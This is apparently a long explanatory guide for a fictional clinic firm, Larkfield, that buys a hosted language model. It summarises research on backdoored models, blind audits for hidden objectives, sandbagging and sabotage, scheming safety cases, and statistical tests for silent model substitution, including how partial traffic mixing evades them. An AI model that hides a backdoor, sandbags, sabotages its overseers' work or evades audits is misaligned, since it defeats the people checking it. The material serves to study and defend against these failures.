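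A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and altered models disagree. Nobody can do that in a practical amount of time if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Cryptographers generally believe they do, though nobody has proved it. Someone with the weights might notice the extra component, which this construction doesn't hide, but still couldn't find an input that activates it. Further training may not remove it either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can build a network that the usual training method leaves unchanged.

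The second construction hides the backdoor from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network with one hidden layer, where the trainer fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the next layer. A malicious trainer follows the same procedure but hides a secret pattern in the random numbers. Adding the pattern to any input reverses the model's decision. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer encryption methods also rely on these problems being hard.

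Goldwasser and colleagues call this second result a proof of concept. It doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor in the weights of a large language model, and they leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the training that normally follows a random start. The first result is more relevant to Larkfield because it applies to any classifier and Larkfield can only query the model. Choosing the next token, as a language model does, is quite like classification. So if Larkfield seriously suspected its supplier of planting a backdoor, it could not rule one out by testing. Neither result is evidence about whether a supplier would plant one.

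An outsider might also plant a backdoor, by publishing corrupted examples that a supplier collects as training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this attacker has much less power. If the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, the model must have learned the rule from those examples during training. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the training process and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the model this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted the theory. But the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and a defender who doesn't yet suspect a backdoor has no obvious way to get them.

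Developers can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that need only queries, but they depend on the correct answers having a suitable mathematical structure, which clinical notes probably lack. Larkfield's more practical protection is the doctor's check of each draft, which may catch an error whether it comes from a backdoor or a badly worded instruction.

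### Blind audits

Most auditors look for faults that are less well hidden than a cryptographic backdoor. Researchers test how well auditors find them by training a model to have a secret fault and asking people who don't know what it is to investigate.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated, and three found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. Between them, the teams used tests of behaviour, tools for reading the model's internals and searches of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data,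 and that the team without them failed. This suggests that the supplier's records can be more useful than more queries, though one team's failure is thin evidence because its members may have been less lucky or less skilled.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reported that an AI agent uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations with each model. Queries alone can evidently reveal a lot when the behaviour shows up in conversation.

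Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on certain tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd behaviors meant to confuse the auditors. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They could query the models and read their internal activity, but they couldn't train them. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models.

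The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it also sometimes improved a harmless model, so the auditors couldn't treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. Fine-tuning was therefore better for finding out what a model can do than whether it had been sandbagging. The study had only one team of auditors, and models deliberately trained to deceive may be harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag without anyone intending it.

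Auditors did much better in Anthropic's own test in January 2026. Treutlein and colleagues trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without teaching them to hide it, and added two harmless ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same review for Anthropic's real releases examined the results. He identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent alone caught only one of the three sabotaging models. It had flagged clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but lost them when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of conversations. A team that buys or builds an automated test should therefore read the worst individual results as well as the average.

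An outsider would probably have found this audit harder, because the sabotaging models misbehaved mostly on Anthropic's own work. Some of the sabotage spread to unrelated coding tasks in a similar format, which made the auditor's job easier, but it didn't generally spread to other kinds of request. A customer testing the models with clinical notes might have seen nothing wrong.

AuditBench allows a more systematic comparison of audit tools. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of an open-weight model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses at the behaviour was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the tested model continued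 as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

That tool works without access to the weights, and it beat every tool that requires access. One of the internal tools, meant to make the model more honest, reduced success to 22.3%. The models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent time investigating them. On the hardest models, which had been trained on demonstrations and then penalized for confessing, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

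The study doesn't show that weight access is useless. The behaviours were artificial, all the main results come from one base model, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the internal tools. A closed endpoint may also reject some of the queries used in the study, because a host can require every input to be a properly formatted conversation. But access to the internals doesn't help much unless the auditor has tools that work and knows how to interpret their output.

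### The case for letting auditors in

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than queries. The experiments partly support this. Larkfield can measure reversed findings well from outside, but queries can't rule out a chosen trigger or show whether a supplier published only its favourable results. Fine-tuning also gave Taylor's auditors something that prompts and internal tools had not.

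*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Higher levels give auditors more access and so justify more confidence. The paper gives its own cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access and duration | Estimated cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
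| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with token probabilities and the option to switch off filters; a few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Some access to internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews; months at least | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
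| 3, high | Full access to all models, records and relevant staff; several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 the paper described level 1 as the peak of current practice and levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. It recommended level 1 as a minimum for all companies near the frontier and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Several of its many authors work for organisations that do such assessments and would presumably get more work if companies followed its recommendations. The argument is still reasonable, because a customer needs to know how thoroughly an auditor looked before relying on "no problems found".

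Brundage and colleagues favor auditing whole companies, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A supplier may have several versions of a model, some with weaker safeguards than the one the auditor saw. It may also change a filter or system message after the audit, which could make the conclusions out of date within days or weeks. A good audit report on the supplier's best-known product would give Larkfield only indirect evidence about the endpoint Larkfield uses.

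### Why suppliers limit access

Suppliers have good reasons not to let every customer inspect a model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the supplier's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. Every outsider with a copy of the weights, or access to the systems that hold them, adds to the risk of theft.

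Suppliers are also entitled to keep some secrets, such as how they prepared their data, and an auditor who works for several competitors could pass them on by accident. Privacy law may stop a supplier from showing its training data, and export controls may keep certain information from foreign auditors.

Audits are also expensive. The supplier's staff have to prepare records, answer questions and help auditors with unfamiliar tools. Larkfield paid its supplier €30,000 last year, and even the cheapest audit in the table would cost many times that. No supplier could support a separate audit for every small customer, and a contractual right to audit would be of little use to a customer that couldn't afford to exercise it.

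Auditors can address some of these objections by working on the supplier's premises, or on computers that let them run tests but not copy anything. Companies do something similar when they show confidential records to a possible buyer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a technical version in which neither side sees the other's secrets, though only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. One auditor could also serve many customers, if the supplier let all of those customers read the findings.

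The three objections are stronger for some levels of access than for others. Security is a strong reason not to hand out weights, but a weak reason for refusing to say whether a test used the host's filters. A supplier that cites security when a customer asks for a list of known faults should explain what an attacker could do with the list.

### What outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could check

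*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how much outsiders can check using published documents. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developer doesn't share), because this would require both exceptional stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation, and Gemini lacked at least one of these. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the argument for three months, and none of the steps they list involved querying the model. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but they otherwise had little contact.

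The reviewers were able to test the reasoning. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this assumption in the safety case, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples behind it. They also found counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, but they show that one change can do enormous damage under ordinary controls without stealth.

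The reviewers could also judge how well DeepMind's published test results supported its conclusions. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show the dangerous abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the more important claim that it lacked those abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model performed as well as it could on the tests, and the reviewers could not check this themselves.

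Barrett and colleagues also could not establish whether "the model" included tools, memory and filters, or which Google employees would use it and under what supervision. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to release Gemini or had written it only as research. This uncertainty matters for the verdict, because they judged the document by the standards of a release decision. They also had to supply their own definition of severe harm, and they never saw a full analysis of the possible hazards, if DeepMind had one.

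Barrett and colleagues doubt that tests of behaviour alone could ever justify such a high-stakes decision, and they want trusted reviewers to have more access as models become more capable. They also recommend that a developer who withholds evidence at least say that it exists and explain its role in the argument. Much of what these six reviewers lacked was ordinary documentation, which DeepMind could have described without giving anyone the weights.

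## Checking that the model in use is the one that was approved

An audit, a system card and Larkfield's own tests each describe a model as it was when it was examined. A month later, the endpoint may be serving a different model under the same name. Nothing in Larkfield's code would break, because the endpoint would still take in text and send back text.

### How a hosted model changes without a new name

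Sometimes the weights change. The supplier may train the model further to block a newly discovered way around its refusals, or start sending requests for an old model to its successor. The host may also quantize the model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. The quantized model's answers are usually similar to the original's but not identical.

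A host also decides which of its servers handles each request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some hosts might switch to lighter models when traffic is heavy. Filters and system messages can also change overnight. The paper mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok served users of the social network X with a modified system message. Grok's makers blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

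Some of the evidence for silent changes is weaker than it looks. A well-known study found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared explicitly different versions, so it shows how much an update can break but isn't an example of a silent change. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite the drop in *Test Before You Deploy* as having happened without any version change.

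### The Anthropic routing fault

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by the supplier Anthropic, describes a better documented case. A fault introduced on 5 August 2025 sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its machines, which made the problem worse. The software news site InfoQ (2025) reported that the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

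Two other faults overlapped with this one. Some misconfigured servers corrupted the output of three Claude models for several days each. A hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, affected a fourth model for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware, and each fault had different symptoms on each kind. Many users saw nothing wrong, so the complaints contradicted one another.

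Anthropic blamed its infrastructure for all of these problems, so the weights presumably stayed the same. It also said that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). Customers have to take the company's word for that, although it published an unusually detailed explanation.

Larkfield would almost certainly have missed the routing fault in its first weeks, even if it had been running 1,000 test consultations through Sonnet 4 every day. When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, about eight of those consultations would have reached a wrong server each day. If the wrong servers made serious errors in 4% of notes instead of the usual 2%, those eight would have added an average of 0.16 errors to the usual 20. Even at the rate of the worst hour, the fault would have added only about three errors, which is less than the normal variation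 from one run to the next.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A more sensitive approach is to compare answers without waiting for errors. Larkfield could save the model's answers when it approves the model, send the same prompts later, and check whether the answers match. But even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently. Endpoints usually choose words partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature. Even at temperature zero, tiny rounding differences between machines can change an answer. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues sent 100 queries for two open models to various hosts with the randomness turned off, and also ran the models themselves, but the outputs never matched exactly.

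The team therefore needs a two-sample test, which checks whether two collections of answers differ by more than chance would explain. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, each possible answer is as likely now as it was at approval.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the difference between the collections with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, k, a function that scores how similar two answers are. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. The formula is:

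MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the approved model, q and q′ are two answers from the endpoint today, and E means the average over prompts and answers. If nothing has changed, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 among the approved answers, 0.46 among today's answers, and 0.38 between the two groups. The MMD is then 0.40 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.10.

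With a limited number of answers, the MMD will rarely be exactly zero even if the model is the same. A permutation test shows how large it could get by chance. The team pools all the answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of the 1,000 shuffled results are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.012, and a team working at the 5% significance level would conclude that the endpoint has changed.

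Gao and colleagues tried their test on compressed versions of five open models and on versions with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a difference that exists) was 77.4%. The test also usually detected a small amount of fine-tuning, even on computer code unrelated to the test prompts.

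They then examined 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Some of these differed as much as answers from a different model would. At the time, only two of the nine hosting companies disclosed optimizations that would alter the answers.

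An endpoint can give different answers from the reference without giving worse ones. On a set of programming problems, endpoints further from the reference tended to differ more from it in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate. Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together AI, a host whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says that Together did not see any of the work before publication.

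### Mixed traffic and honest differences

Cai and colleagues showed that a host could evade this test by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. When 20% of the answers came from a compressed version of a large Llama model, the test's power fell to about 5%. This matched its false alarm rate, so it could no longer detect the substitution. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the compressed version.

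They also warned about false alarms, because two honest hosts can run the same weights with different serving software and produce noticeably different text. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. The models' answers often gave the correct family, but they gave the right size or degree of compression less than 5% of the time, and a system message could change the answer to a different model. Benchmark scores also reveal little about compression. One large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and 77.8% after compression.

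*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that is harder to evade. The auditor sends ordinary user prompts, each only once, so a host can't easily recognise the audit and answer it with the genuine model. The auditor also runs the claimed model locally to generate 100 answers to each prompt, then scores these and the endpoint's answer by how unlikely their words are under the local model. The endpoint's score is ranked among the local 100. If the two models are the same, the ranks from 100 prompts should be spread evenly, but if they cluster near one end, the endpoint is probably running a different model.

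Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted answers from none to all. Their test had an average power of 39% against a heavily compressed Gemma model, compared with 21% for MMD. The two tests had almost equal power against a heavily compressed Llama model. Neither could reliably detect the lightest compression they tried.

In one case, MMD flagged a Mistral endpoint in every trial because the host left out a space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, MMD flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials. A team checking only for different weights would count flags caused by the missing space as false alarms, because a missing space is no evidence of different weights. But it could still break a template that Larkfield uses to split a draft into fields.

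The most recent proposal tries to allow for honest differences between hosts. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, assume that a host's settings make all its answers somewhat more or less predictable, while a substitute model produces individual answers that the claimed model finds very unlikely. Their method works in three steps:

- score how surprising each answer is to the claimed model;
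- find the single temperature that best accounts for the whole batch;
- count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.

The auditor compares the count with a threshold set by running the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 plausible host configurations.

On 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues regarded as honest, the test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It worked worst when the substitute was an earlier release of the claimed model. In one such setting, it never detected the substitution more than 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

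These results come from a company testing its own method. The researchers relied mainly on the hosts' own descriptions and a short probe to decide which endpoints served the stated model, so an endpoint that passed might still have been using a substitute. They also built the mixtures themselves rather than finding a host that was serving one. Even so, the test seems to be a real improvement for a team that uses someone else's endpoint for an open-weight model. Under the same broad calibration, the two older tests never detected the 10% mixtures in the main comparison.

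### What a customer of a closed model can test

Larkfield's supplier keeps its weights private, so Larkfield can't use the rank-based test or API-TAIL, both of which compare the endpoint with a local copy. It can't test whether the endpoint is running the model described in the system card. If the supplier tested one version in January and Larkfield first received a slightly different one in March, Larkfield would not have the January version to compare it with.

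Larkfield can test whether the endpoint has changed since March if it saved enough output then. Gao and colleagues note that the reference answers in their test can come from the same endpoint at an earlier date. Finding no change would show that Larkfield still has roughly the model it approved, including any hidden behaviour it had from the start.

A cheaper method uses log-probabilities, the logarithms of token probabilities, which some endpoints return. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The values fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, so the method compares their averages over many requests, again with a permutation test. In the laboratory, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146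 for the MMD test. But only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts, returned log-probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes using only the tokens an endpoint returns. At temperature zero, an endpoint should always choose the most likely token. For a few prompts, though, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and rounding differences decide which one appears, so repeated requests can return either. A small change in the weights breaks the tie, and the endpoint then returns only one of them.

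To find such prompts, the researchers sent many very short prompts three times each and kept those that received more than one answer. About three quarters of 131 endpoints had at least one such prompt. The customer chooses five of them and collects 50 answers to each as a reference. For each later check, it requests three new answers to each prompt. In laboratory tests, this method was far more accurate than any other text-only method at the same price.

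Three answers to one prompt prove little, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will be the same a quarter of the time by chance. The researchers therefore averaged over the prompts and counted only differences that lasted at least four days. They found changes at eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. A customer who hadn't read the changelog would have been using a different model under the old name.

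| Test | What the customer needs | Use with a closed model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Several answers to each prompt from both sides | Can test for change since the customer saved its answers | Easily misses a small share of substituted answers |
| Rank-based test | The weights, and one answer to each prompt | None | Weak against light compression |
| API-TAIL | The weights, and a few hundred answers | None | Can miss a close relative of the claimed model |
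| Log-probability tracking | An endpoint that returns log-probabilities | Can test for change | Most endpoints don't return them |
| Tied prompts | Prompts on which the model is undecided | Can test for change | Some endpoints have no such prompts |

The cheap tests would probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault too. Sending five prompts three times each makes 15 requests a day. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the chance that any of those 15 would reach the wrong server is only about 11%. At 16%, two or three would, but a couple of odd answers would not look like a lasting change.

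### What tracking 189 endpoints found

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also used log-probabilities to monitor 189 commercial endpoints from ten hosts every hour for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the next 24. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only when the difference was both large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

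They identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the changes involved open-weight models, which made up most of the sample. The 37 endpoints run by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which seem to have served mainly closed models, had three changes in about 11 years of combined tracking, while the others had 34 in about 31 years. Choosing an open-weight model therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay the same if somebody else hosts it.

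In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some hosts about changes the team had already noticed. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers therefore had no confirmation that their 37 cases were real changes. Their method also can't distinguish new weights from new serving software, and one case was probably a superficial change in how the host converted tokens into text.

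No changes were detected in OpenAI's 19 endpoints over 6.9 endpoint-years. That is encouraging, but by the 3/n rule from the previous section, the true rate could still be about 0.4 large changes per endpoint per year. Smaller changes would not have met the reporting threshold.

### Deciding whether the notes have got worse

Larkfield needs regression tests to find out whether its notes have suffered, because a change test can't measure that. Suppose Larkfield reruns its 1,000 consultations after an alarm and finds serious errors in 35 notes, compared with 20 at approval. The combined error rate is 55 in 2,000, or 2.75%. If both runs had that underlying rate, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(0.0275 × 0.9725 × 2/1,000), or about 0.73 percentage points. The actual difference is 1.5 points, or about 2.05 standard errors. A difference at least that large in either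 direction would happen by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04).

Larkfield can get more from the same data by counting the notes that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, as it did when it tested the brevity instruction. Suppose 20 notes that were right in March are now wrong, and five that were wrong are now right. The difference of 15 among 25 changed notes gives z = 15/√25 = 3, which is much stronger evidence of a change.

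Running this test every day at the 5% level would give Larkfield about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) even if the model never changed. About half of them would be apparent improvements, but after a few months the staff would probably stop investigating any of the alarms.

Larkfield could keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5% by setting a much stricter daily threshold of about z = 3.8. In the simple comparison, z reaches that level only when there are 52 errors instead of 20, so the test would usually miss a doubling of the error rate.

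A better plan is to rerun the consultations after an alarm and act only if the second run confirms it. If the two runs were independent, both would cross the 5% threshold by chance only about once a year. They aren't quite independent, because Larkfield compares both with the same result from March. If the March score was high by chance, later runs will look worse by comparison. Larkfield should therefore run the consultations several times before approval and use the average as its baseline.

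Larkfield would also save money by running a cheap change test every hour or day and the full set of consultations only after an alarm, as Chauvin and colleagues recommend for log-probability tracking. Because the cheap tests can miss partial faults, Larkfield should still do a full run occasionally and track how often doctors correct their drafts. If its clinics produced 20,000 notes a day and doctors caught every serious error, a full day with 16% of requests on the wrong servers would add about 64 corrections to the usual 400, an increase of more than three times the normal day-to-day variation.

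### What version pinning fixes

Larkfield can prevent some changes by pinning the model version. Suppliers often sell the same model under a dated name, which should always refer to one version, and an undated name, which the supplier can switch to a newer version at any time. A product that calls the dated name should keep its model until somebody at Larkfield changes the setting or the supplier retires the version.

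Pinning depends on a promise that the customer can't fully check. The promise may also cover only the weights, so Larkfield should ask whether it includes the host's system message, filters, default settings and serving software. The Anthropic faults, for example, degraded the output of existing models while the model names stayed the same, so pinning would not have protected customers from them.

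A pinned version also doesn't get later improvements. If the supplier discovers that the model can be tricked into revealing earlier parts of a conversation, the supplier may fix the problem only in the next version. Larkfield would then have to choose between keeping a version with a known weakness and switching to one it hasn't tested. It can decide more quickly if it has a test procedure ready.

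In principle, a supplier could prove which weights it was using. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can produce a signed statement of the software and weights running inside it. A supplier of a closed model could publish a fingerprint of the approved weights without revealing the weights, and customers could compare the fingerprint with the signed statement. Cai and colleagues ran a small model this way on an Nvidia chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, it handled about 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to begin an answer than without the protection.

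The main obstacle is that suppliers have to agree to do it. Customers would also need to trust the chip's manufacturer. The proof would show only that the approved software was running, so it might not reveal a fault like Anthropic's compiler bug, which was already hidden in the software.

### An update procedure

Chishti and colleagues propose a way for the customer to decide when to accept a new version. The customer's team first writes a production contract, a set of measurable requirements for the model's behaviour rather than a legal agreement. It then sorts its regression tests by type of risk, runs each one several times, and records the results with the model version and the date. A compatibility gate compares the results in each category with the required level. If a category falls short, the team reviews the update and may change its instructions or workflow, switch to a fallback,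 and test again.

The separate categories matter because an update can improve the overall result while making one important category worse. Suppose the new version reduces Larkfield's serious errors from 20 to 16, but omitted allergies rise from one to six. A gate based on the total would let the update through. The increase in omitted allergies is too small to be statistically conclusive, but six notes are quick to read, and Larkfield should read them before any doctor uses the new version.

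For Larkfield, the procedure might look like this:

1. Keep the live product on the pinned version and record its instructions, settings, filters and retrieval program.
2. Run the new version several times on the same consultations, without changing anything else.
3. Check reversed findings, allergies, doses and formatting separately, and read every new error that could harm a patient.
4. Have a named person accept the update, reject it or ask for changes.
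5. Release it to a small group first, and keep the old version available until the corrections from that group look normal.

The gate works only for updates that Larkfield can refuse. If the supplier changes the model behind a pinned name, the new behaviour is already in the product by the time the tests detect it. Larkfield can then suspend the feature, add checks or move to another model, so the procedure should specify who may take each of these steps and what test result would justify it.

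Chishti and colleagues have only preliminary evidence for their method. They ran 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models through the ordinary web interface, three to five times each. Some newer models did worse at producing data in a required format, while performance on database and login code remained stable. One model's database function passed every test on one day and failed a test the next, which they say suggests a silent change. It could also have been ordinary variation, since they report that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another.

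They admit that they set their pass marks by intuition and don't know how many runs are enough. Their example contract for a coding assistant requires perfect formatting and no security violations. A team can require a perfect score in its tests, but by the 3/n rule, no number of passing runs can prove that the model will never fail.

### What a downloaded model's records prove

A team that downloads a model and runs it itself has much better ways to check the model's identity. It can calculate a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string that identifies the file's contents. Changing a single digit in one weight changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256. If Larkfield records the hashes when it approves a model and gets the same ones every time it starts the server, it is loading the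 same files.

Besides the weights, Larkfield should record hashes for the configuration, the tokenizer (which divides text into tokens) and the template that formats each conversation, because these files also affect the model's behaviour. It should keep its serving software at a fixed version, since identical weights can give different answers on different software. If it compresses the weights, it needs new hashes and a record of the compression method.

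A matching hash is only as trustworthy as its source, because someone who breaks into a download page could replace both the model and the hash beside it. A digital signature gives better protection. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly these files. Larkfield still has to make sure that the public key belongs to the publisher, and someone who stole the secret key could sign a malicious model. A valid signature is also no evidence of quality, because a publisher can sign a model that omits allergies or contains a backdoor.

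A lineage record describes where a model came from, including its parent model, its training data and any later fine-tuning, merging or compression. If the publisher signs the record, Larkfield knows who made those claims, but they could still be false or incomplete. When Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 models, those from the same family usually gave similar answers, which suggests a rough check. If a model is recorded as a descendant of Llama but writes nothing like it, Larkfield should ask the publisher why. Similar answers would be only weak evidence that the record is correct, because unrelated models can also resemble each other.

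The lineage record is most useful when researchers discover a fault in an older model. Hashes identify exact copies of the faulty files, but every fine-tuned or compressed descendant has different hashes. Larkfield could use the record to see that its model descends from the faulty one, which it might not otherwise realise. It would then know to test for the fault, which later training may have removed, left unchanged or made harder to find.

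## When the tools for testing and monitoring also come from outside

Regression tests and change alarms help only if the tools behind them work, and a company of Larkfield's size probably bought most of those tools too. It might rent a judge model to score notes, a filter to screen inputs and outputs, and a logging service to store every query. It might buy a test suite, a ready-made set of questions and expected answers. Before letting the assistant act on patient records, it might rent a hosted test environment, a simulated clinic where mistakes can't harm patients, or pay a testing firm to do all the testing.

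| What the team buys | What it takes on trust | How it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Its scores match those of a competent person | Run it on a sample that people have already labelled |
| Safety filter | It blocks what the seller claims and lets ordinary text through | Send it harmful and harmless examples from the team's own work, and count both kinds of mistake |
| Test suite | The expected answers are right, and the model did not see them in training | Answer a random sample by hand; write similar new questions and compare the scores |
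| Logging service | It keeps every record, complete and unaltered | Send queries with known contents and look for them in the log |
| Hosted test environment | Nothing inside it can reach the outside world | Try to reach a harmless outside address before every run |
| Testing firm | Its staff are competent and report what they find | Ask for the raw transcripts; include a version of the product with a known fault, without telling the testers |

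Most of these checks involve giving the tool a case whose answer the team already knows. They are worth doing because a broken tool often produces the same readings as a healthy product. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title phrase for a failure that looks normal on every deployed measurement. For example, if Larkfield's logging service dropped its longest records, the consultations most likely to contain omissions would disappear from the log, and the measured error rate would probably fall.

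One of Bajaj's examples is a fault in TRL, an open-source library for training models. One wrong line corrupted the training calculation while all the curves developers normally watch looked fine. A contributor found it only by comparing the code with another developer's published specification. In another example, a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five checks while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

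Bajaj classified 53% of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. A buyer can't use that figure to estimate how often tools fail silently, because the incidents come from court documents, regulatory filings and public postmortems, which cover only failures that somebody eventually noticed. Bajaj also makes a more useful distinction between failures that a team could catch by adding a known check and failures that none of its existing signals could reveal. To catch the second kind, the team needs a different source of evidence, such as people reading the outputs.

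### Checking a judge model against people

Suppose Larkfield rents a judge model to look for reversed findings. Two clinicians label 1,000 notes without seeing the judge's verdicts, settle their disagreements, and identify 20 notes that contain a reversed finding. The judge flags 16 of those 20, along with 49 of the 980 correct notes. Its verdicts match the clinicians' on 947 notes, and a seller might well advertise that 94.7% agreement, even though a program that marked every note correct would match on 980.

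Larkfield should therefore look at missed faults and false alarms separately. The judge catches 80% of the faulty notes and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Because good notes are so much more common, only 16 of its 65 flags, about a quarter, are correct.

The 80% is also uncertain because the test included only 20 faulty notes. Catching 16 of them is compatible with a true catch rate from about 56% to 94%. Larkfield could get a better estimate by taking a few hundred correct notes and reversing one finding in each, although these artificial errors may be easier for the judge to catch than the ones the model makes.

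Once it knows the two rates, Larkfield can estimate how many faults there are in notes that nobody has read. If the judge flags a share q of all notes, catches a share s of the faulty ones and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, then:

true fault rate = (q − f) / (s − f)

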